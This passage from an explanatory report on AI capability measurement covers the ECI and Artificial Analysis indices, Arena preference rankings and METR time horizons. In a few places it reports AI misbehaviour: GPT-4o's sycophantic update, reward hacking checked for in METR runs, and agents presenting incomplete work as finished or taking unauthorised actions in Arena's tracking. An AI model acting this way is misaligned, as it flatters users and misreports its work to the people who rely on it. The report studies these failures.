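One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index's zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. A point also does not correspond to a fixed gain in benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on the competition practice paper and GPT-5 scored 87%, while on the easier tiers of FrontierMath they scored 1% and 25%. GPT-4, with an index of about 126, had already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level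 word problems, so another 20 index points could add little to that score.

The two anchor models have no margin of error, and the margins for other models describe their position relative to those two. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fall inside that interval, all within 1.5 points of Fable 5, so the index can't establish which of the four is best.

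### Whether capability has a natural unit

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Under the formula, any 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. The factor depends on the benchmark, and is about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. These figures measure the change in a model's odds of passing those tests, not how much more capable the model is.

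A more basic objection is that the equal intervals come from the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues used the logistic curve partly because it is simple and partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S shape. Someone could stretch the top of the ability scale and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The new curves would predict exactly the same scores and put the models in the same order, but the gaps between the strongest models would be wider. The scores alone cannot show which scale is right. Preferring the original requires assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape when ability is measured properly, which cannot be checked independently.

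An index built from benchmark scores can arguably show only that one model is better than another, not how much better. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has the same limitation. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and puts corundum at 9 and diamond at 10, although direct measurements show that diamond is several times as hard. There is no equivalent direct measurement of a language model's capability.

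The ECI rises in roughly straight lines over time, even though release dates play no part in the calculation, and supporters of indices can cite this in their defense. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. This regularity is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that each point represents the same amount of capability, because capability itself may not grow at a constant rate. If progress were speeding up, a scale that compressed the upper range could still show a straight line. Testers also keep writing harder benchmarks in response to better models, so the range of tests that defines the scale changes as models improve.

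The change from 6 to 14 points a year is harder to dismiss, since a smooth change of scale cannot make a trend's slope change abruptly. A change in the mix of benchmarks could, however, and the date of the break is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had searched for a break in their own index and found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. But when they ran the same search on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations and then seeking confirmation from other evidence.

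A stronger reply is that the index predicts results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues took models for which METR had measured a time horizon, used about 60% of them to relate the index to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the relationship on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but on only about ten models, which is too few for the figure to mean much.

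This is good evidence that the ECI captures something broader than skill at particular tests, but it doesn't give the index a unit. The relationship is a straight line only because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so each extra index point adds more hours to the horizon than the one before.

Some comparisons of step size are still valid despite the objection. GPT-4 has an ECI of 126 and Fable 5 has 162, with o3 and GPT-5 between them at 147 and 150. The step from GPT-4 to Fable 5 contains the step from o3 to GPT-5, so it is larger on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. This reasoning doesn't apply to the steps from 130 to 140 and from 150 to 160, because neither contains the other. Showing that progress has accelerated requires comparing steps like these.

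Published versions of the index support this. The table below compares an earlier edition of the ECI, built from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, with the September 2026 edition and with AECI, Anthropic's version. The AECI figures are Kaplan's, as oaoage and 机器之心 report them.

| Model | Earlier ECI | ECI, September 2026 | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.4 | 128.8 | 127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 130 | 130 |
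| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 | 141.8 | about 140 |
| o1 | 140.7 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | 149 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 162.5 | 169.9 |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, but the gaps between them differ. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 16 points in the first column, 18 in the second and 22 in the third. GPT-5's lead over o3 was nearly 6 points in the earlier ECI and is 3 in the later one, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI refits every model together when new results arrive, so a model's index can change even if nobody has tested it again.

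Anthropic calculates AECI by the same general method from internal and public benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's approach. Internal tests are less likely to leak into training data, and Anthropic can make them hard enough for its latest models, but outsiders can't check them for faults. AECI and the ECI nearly agree on most of the models up to early 2025, then differ by more than 7 points on Fable 5. A different unit would not explain this gap, because stretching the whole scale would also have separated their figures for o1 and GPT-4.5. Scores on the two indices are therefore not interchangeable.

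### What one number combines

The formula gives each model a single ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, but it predicts scores fairly well. On average, its predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. Some of the remaining errors are systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

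Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns in nearly the same data using principal components analysis. This technique first finds the combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second combination, unrelated to the first, that accounts for as much of the rest as possible. The first component roughly matched the general ability that the ECI measures. The second described models that were strong at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models often have this profile. Together the two components explained most of the variation in scores.

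Two models with the same ECI can therefore suit different jobs. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds this pattern across most generations of Claude, although the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general index.

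These indices show where a particular model is strong, but not which field has advanced faster, because the calculation scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If software skills had improved twice as fast as mathematical skills over several years, the two indices would not show it.

An index also misses abilities that its benchmarks leave out. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a large improvement in hacking alone would barely raise it. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to build a separate Cyber ECI. An index also depends on how many of its benchmarks test each ability. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions were the same. A collection with many programming benchmarks will therefore favour models good at programming, even if nobody intended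 it to.

### Artificial Analysis's index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, is a weighted average of results from tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. An average is easier to follow than a statistical fit and requires no assumption about the shape of a curve. But the company has to choose the weights, and it must replace tests as they saturate, because a test that every leading model passes adds the same amount to all their scores.

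In the company's separate Coding Agent Index, some rankings depend on the weights more than others. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 62 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 55. Astra did better on Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a computer's command line (56% against 37%), and on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which asks questions about code (62% against 54%). It did worse on DeepSWE, a programming test (68% against 72%). A plain average of the three gives Astra 62 and Sol 54, close to the published figures. DeepSWE would need more than two-thirds of the total weight to put Sol ahead, so Astra would stay ahead on these tests under most choices of weights. Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 62, and almost any change of weights could break its tie with Astra.

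The main Intelligence Index can also rise while scores on some tasks fall. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53, six points more than Sol, but Astra scored about 45 rating points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks drawn from 44 occupations. Astra took 24 turns per task there, compared with Sol's 45. A customer could reasonably choose Sol for such tasks despite its lower index.

Comparisons can also change with the version of the index. In its launch-week assessment, quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis judged Astra similar to Sol on the Intelligence Index. The September article later put Astra six points ahead. Artificial Analysis's page for the model gives a different score, 57, also at maximum effort. The most likely reason is a change in the set of tests, since names such as GDPval-AA v2 and Terminal-Bench v4.0 show that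 the tests are versioned. The same page gives Astra 43 at low effort, a 14-point difference that is more than twice its published lead over Sol. Scores on the index are comparable only when they come from the same version and the effort settings are known.

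## Human preference rankings

Every benchmark needs a rule for marking answers, but there is no such rule for much of what people ask chatbots to do, such as writing a condolence letter. Preference rankings avoid this problem because the person who asked the question picks the better of two answers.

Arena runs the best-known ranking of this kind. University researchers opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. In April 2025, Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment by its scores. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

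### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models side by side, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation, and then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each model a rating R, and predicts that model A will beat model B with probability

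P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If the ratings are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, and A's chance is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 400-point lead gives A odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance. Chess Elo ratings use the same scale.

To find the ratings, Arena runs a logistic regression on all the votes. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The regression finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rate two models relative to each other even if no vote compared them directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's rating is 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. That prediction assumes that one number describes each model, so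 it can fail if, say, A writes well and C is better at mathematics.

The formula has the same structure as the ECI's, with an opponent's strength in place of a benchmark's difficulty. A rating point has a clearer meaning than an ECI point because it corresponds to a definite change in the odds of winning a vote. But only differences between ratings matter, so votes can never lower every model's rating at once. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena's data, counts a tie as half a win for each model and discards "both are bad" votes. Counting those votes as ties would not record that both answers were bad, because a tie between two good answers is scored the same way.

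### Style control

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bold type and lists. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how Arena separates this preference from the rest of a model's rating. They add the differences in style between the two answers to the regression as if they were extra competitors. The term for length is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

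A 20-token difference is 0.02 of the combined length for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The regression estimates how much extra length raises the chance of winning, regardless of which model wrote the answer, and excludes that effect from the model's rating. Suppose that A leads B by 100 points, but A always writes more and its extra length accounts for 60 of those points. Its lead after controlling for length is 40 points, which corresponds to winning 56% of votes between answers of equal length.

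Li and colleagues found that length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

The method can also remove real differences in quality. A worked explanation is longer than a bare answer and often more likely to be right, and a regression on past votes cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised trials. The effect of style also varies between settings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company returned to uncontrolled ratings for its search ranking in August 2025 while it studied how style affected votes there.

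Arena has since corrected for other biases in the same way. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Correcting the votes does not help if the model on the leaderboard is not the one people can use. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a rating that put it second on the leaderboard, but that rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. When Arena ranked the released version later that month, it came 32nd. On Arena's text leaderboard (2026) of 22 November, the released version is 260th of 427, eight places below Llama 3.1 405B,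 which Meta released nine months before Maverick.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon had been privately testing unreleased models on the site. A company could enter several variants and withdraw the scores it did not like. In the most extreme case the paper found, Meta had tested 27 variants before a release.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good. If random error typically shifts each measured rating by 10 points, the highest of 27 equal variants will be rated about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes remove this inflation. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Private testing also lets a company learn which style of answer voters like and release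 the variant that uses it, an advantage that remains after fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues also found that 61.4% of Arena's data went to companies with proprietary models, and that training on such data improves a model's rank. These companies therefore had more opportunity to train their models on the kind of question that voters ask.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the critics and promised improvements, but disputed several facts. The critics had put open-source models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, while Arena put the share of open models at 40.9%. Much of the difference probably comes from whether "open" includes models with downloadable weights but unpublished training data. The choice of definition affects how unequal the treatment of open models appears, but not whether a company that can hide its worst results will end up with a flattering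 score.

### The GPT-4o update

User approval can mislead a developer even without competition for rank. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they seemed to want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

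The update had done well on the measures OpenAI was tracking. A small group of users who tried it before the release liked it, although some expert testers felt that its manner was slightly off. OpenAI was also training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time.

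Users who give a thumbs-up are rating one answer from a known product, whereas Arena voters compare two anonymous answers. In both cases, people record their reaction when they read the answer, before they can find out whether the advice was any good.

### Why votes say less about stronger models

Votes can separate two models only on prompts where their answers differ in quality. In November 2025, Arena classified 5.5% of its users' prompts as expert-level. If one model won 80% of the votes on those prompts and half the votes on all the others, it would win 51.7% of votes overall. That is a lead of about 11 rating points, compared with 241 on the expert prompts alone. As more models answer everyday questions well, more of the differences between them appear in only a small share of the votes. Arena's separate expert ranking reduces this problem but is based on fewer votes.

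People who ask harder questions often cannot check the answers. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, explaining that votes may not always reflect accuracy because checking claims is slow. Its automated system extracted more than 2 million claims from real conversations and checked them against the web. In ordinary text conversations, 87% of the claims were true, and models made about five claims per answer. If errors were spread at random, half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but a careful voter would still find many errors.

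Arena found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and preference. Most top models' ratings fell as Arena gave accuracy more weight. OpenAI's models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply. Accuracy alone would also be a poor guide, because a model can avoid false claims by giving uninformative answers. At Arena's default accuracy weight of 25%, neither an inaccurate model nor an unhelpful one can reach the top of the ranking.

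A voter who cannot check an answer may judge it by how convincing it sounds, and models have become very convincing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes their conclusion that training people does not appear to close the gap.

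The models in the experiment were trying to change people's minds, which models on Arena are not asked to do, so the experiment does not show that persuasion has distorted the leaderboard. When two models are equally persuasive, the better answer can still win. The risk is that a more persuasive model will beat a more accurate one. This risk grows if developers train models to win votes, because the training could reward persuasiveness even when the answers are less accurate.

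### What votes measure well

Preference rankings have some advantages over fixed tests. Users keep writing new questions, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training. *Chatbot Arena*, the 2024 paper in which the platform's founders described their method, emphasised the variety of these questions. People can also reward clarity, tact and a good guess at what the questioner meant, which are hard to score automatically. A ranking by comparison also has no maximum score, although the gaps between models may become too small to measure.

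Comparisons are also steadier than other human judgements. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, so new voters don't explain the whole rise. But in 2024 the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend. People seem to have raised their standards as better models appeared, without changing their minds about which of two old models was better.

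The same data give opposite impressions of how much models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored 78% against an average model from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Over the same period, the share of all votes that rejected both answers rose from 19.4% to 20.6%, which alone would suggest that models had not improved.

Preferences also depend on who votes and how. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that collects comparisons during users' ordinary chats and controls for loading time as well as style. In September 2025, that ranking put GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026 has them in the opposite order, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 92nd and GPT-5 Chat at 126th.

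### Text and agent rankings in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ordered many leading models differently from the capability indices. The table compares Epoch AI's ECI scores with positions on Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November.

| Model | ECI | Position on text leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 96th |
| o3 | 147.1 | 119th |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 113th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 7th |
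| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 10th |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 6th |

Fable 5 is 7 points above Opus 4.6 on the ECI, but they are one point apart on the text leaderboard, at 1,504 and 1,503, so voters hardly distinguish them. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, is only eighth, at 1,502. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first, at 1,527, and has an expected win rate of 54% against Fable 5.2. The top 15 models span 34 points. Positions this close can depend on very few votes. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Huang and colleagues that dropping a handful of preferences can change which model comes first.

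OpenAI has no model in the top 15, although GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Fable 5 on the ECI. Among the company's older models, GPT-4.5 ranks above o3, which matches their order on pretraining loss but not on the ECI. Loss is unlikely to be the reason, because a March 2025 version of GPT-4o also ranks above o3. That version is 101st, while the original GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss as o3, is 236th. Willison's summary of OpenAI's account (2025) mentions five major updates to the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and the March version most likely ranks higher because OpenAI had tuned it for conversation.

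Arena's newer rankings of agents look quite different. They do not use votes between pairs of answers. Arena assigns a model at random to each session in which a user asks an agent to do some work, and then observes what happens. Random assignment means that no model gets easier tasks or kinder users on average, so a difference in outcomes is evidence of a difference between models. When the ranking opened in June 2026, Arena averaged five signals:

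- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered complaints
- whether the agent put mistakes right when corrected
- how quickly it recovered from errors at the command line
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

The order of the leading models on this kind of ranking is closer to their order on the indices. In August 2026 Arena estimated that Claude Opus 5 improved outcomes by 12.2% over a baseline mix of models and GPT-5.6 Sol by 10.9%, and their ECI scores are also close. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Fable 5.2 is first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra is sixth with 1,313. Gemini 4 Carbon, the favourite in conversation, is seventh with 1,291.

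The agent rankings depend on how Arena defines its signals. Until the end of September, the score for handling corrections gave no credit to models that needed no correction. Arena changed it because this put the newest models at a disadvantage. Users can also approve work they have not checked. Arena has seen agents present incomplete work as finished, and in October it added a separate index of failures such as deceptive completion and unauthorised actions.

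The order of the top models also depends on which signal is used. Fable 5.2 has a large lead on the coding index, but when Arena ranks models by task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1,346 points, Fable 5.2 has 1,338 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,334. Fable 5.2's lead on the index comes from praise, responsiveness to correction and reliability at the command line. A typical coding task takes an hour and costs $33 with Fable 5.2, compared with 26 minutes and $8.60 with Opus 5.5.

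## Task time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how many hours they take skilled people. Hours are a familiar unit, while index points and rating points mean little outside their own scales, and this has helped make METR's chart one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. The hours are harder to interpret than they look, because they depend on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted to the results.

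### From timed tasks to a curve

Every task in METR's suite comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. One of the shortest of the original 170 tasks is picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

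METR gets these times from hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience. For the original study, they spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts, according to Kwa and colleagues. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each task, which limits the influence of one slow attempt. For example, times of one, one and four hours have an ordinary average of two hours but a geometric mean of about 1 hour 35 minutes. METR uses an expert's estimate for tasks that have no reliable human time. These tasks make up 29% of the larger suite that METR adopted in January 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

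METR then gives the same instructions to an agent and runs it on each task six times, down from eight in the original study. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance, so that every run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where the agent passes the scoring program without doing the task. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

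Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is the slope of the curve and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. METR knows t and estimates h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The main difference from the ECI is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, while the ECI infers it from the models' scores. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so nine variants of one task together count three times as much as a single task.

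### GPT-5's two horizons

In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported METR's first estimate for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the whole logistic curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. The 50% horizon, 137 minutes, is 5.48 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is 2.45 doublings. The curve's slope per doubling of task length, β, is therefore 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.565.

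With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by e^(−0.565), or 0.57. The curve predicts that it succeeds at 66% of one-hour tasks, 36% of tasks lasting about four and a half hours, and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Extending the curve to shorter tasks gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

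The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.386/β)

If every new model has the same slope, the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate. But suppose GPT-5's successor has a 50% horizon twice as long, at 274 minutes, and a flatter slope of 0.45. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 5.5 to 8.5, and the 80% horizon is 32 minutes, up by less than a third. The flatter curve means the model has improved more on long tasks than on short ones, so it can sometimes complete much longer tasks but is only slightly more reliable on moderate ones.

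Something similar happened on a smaller scale between o3 and GPT-5. The 50% horizon rose by 49%, from 92 to 137 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by 25%, from 20 to 25 minutes. The gap between these increases may be due to chance. Alexander Barry, working for METR, tried a version of the method that gives all models the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did on 11 of 12 measures. With a single slope, both horizons must rise by the same percentage, so the better predictions suggest that much of the apparent variation in slopes is noise.

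### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task. The most common misreading is that the model works on its own for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up.

A two-hour horizon applies to the kinds of tasks METR tested, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and not to everything a person can do in two hours. When METR studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it takes many hours in total. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a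 thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would need less time. Partly for this reason, METR rejects the conclusion that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do a professional's daily job.

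A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on human time and each run were independent. An agent may therefore be much more or much less dependable on one kind of job than its horizon suggests.

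### Doubling times from March 2025 to May 2026

METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and Kwa and colleagues later estimated o3's at 110 minutes. They read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, perhaps because it was failing at harder tasks.

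In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite had 228 tasks, and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR gives these doubling times for the two suites:

| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
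| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old estimates in both columns. The starting date affects the doubling time more than the task suite does. On the original tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 to 109 days when the trend starts in 2024. The new tasks shortened it further because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

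The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the new suite is 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under three hours to just over twelve hours. On the old suite, the upper bound was 21 hours.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated from the January figures that time horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

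The suite was soon too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. At that level, models with very different horizons pass similar numbers of the longest tasks. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 64% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon should pass 76%. If all 31 of the longest tasks took eight hours, the two models would differ by only about four tasks. A few faulty or unusually easy tasks could therefore double or halve a model's measured horizon.

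Adding long tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

### The November 2026 suite

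METR replaced its ageing measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on longer and harder tasks whose results a computer can check, and on more open-ended work relevant to AI research. On the checkable tasks, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

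A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year, so the slowdown some expected had not appeared in the trend. Whether progress has sped up since January depends on the comparison. The new doubling time is shorter than the 131 days METR had estimated for models since 2023 but longer than the 89 days for models since 2024, and the tasks have also changed.

Small differences in the rate change forecasts substantially. Kwa and colleagues had projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, public models would get there around September 2027. Early in 2026, a METR researcher expected even faster progress, guessing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. At the November rate, public models would need almost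 seven months to go from 27 hours to 100. However, the guess was about tasks like those in METR's older suite, and the same model could have a longer horizon on those than on the new ones.

Progress was harder to describe on work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

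The models had still improved. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design could pass that bar and METR's staff would still not use it.

These results are hard to convert into a time horizon, which requires a pass mark and a human completion time for every task. Researchers can disagree about whether an evaluation is good, and a better design may take no longer to produce than a worse one. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

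### Criticisms and METR's replies

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the most sweeping attack on the measure, arguing that it supports no meaningful conclusions. METR did not comment before the essay appeared, but its publications address most of the objections. METR's *Notes* also lists a January 2026 piece in which Kwa explains the measure's limitations and corrects misinterpretations.

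Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer scores them, the agent has nobody to cooperate or compete with, single mistakes rarely do much harm, and little changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues had already listed these differences from real work. In their data, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. That half excludes all tasks of under a minute, so the figure isn't directly comparable with success rates on the whole suite. METR's main reply is that performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate. This supports the trend in time horizons but not their level, and METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work.

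Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 task families in the largest part of the original suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR's best evidence against a large effect comes from testing agents on repairs to METR's own code, which the models could not have seen. The agents did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times predicted, although the set was small.

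Witkin's most serious objection concerns the people METR timed. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for finishing and for being fastest. Suppose a person earned $80 an hour on a task that took people two hours on average. Finishing at any speed earned an $80 bonus, and finishing fastest earned another $160. With four people attempting each task, each had on average a one-in-four chance of being fastest, so the speed bonus was worth about $40, while an extra hour of work paid $80. The incentive to hurry was therefore weak, but this does not show that anyone slowed down, and METR asked people to work as quickly as they could.

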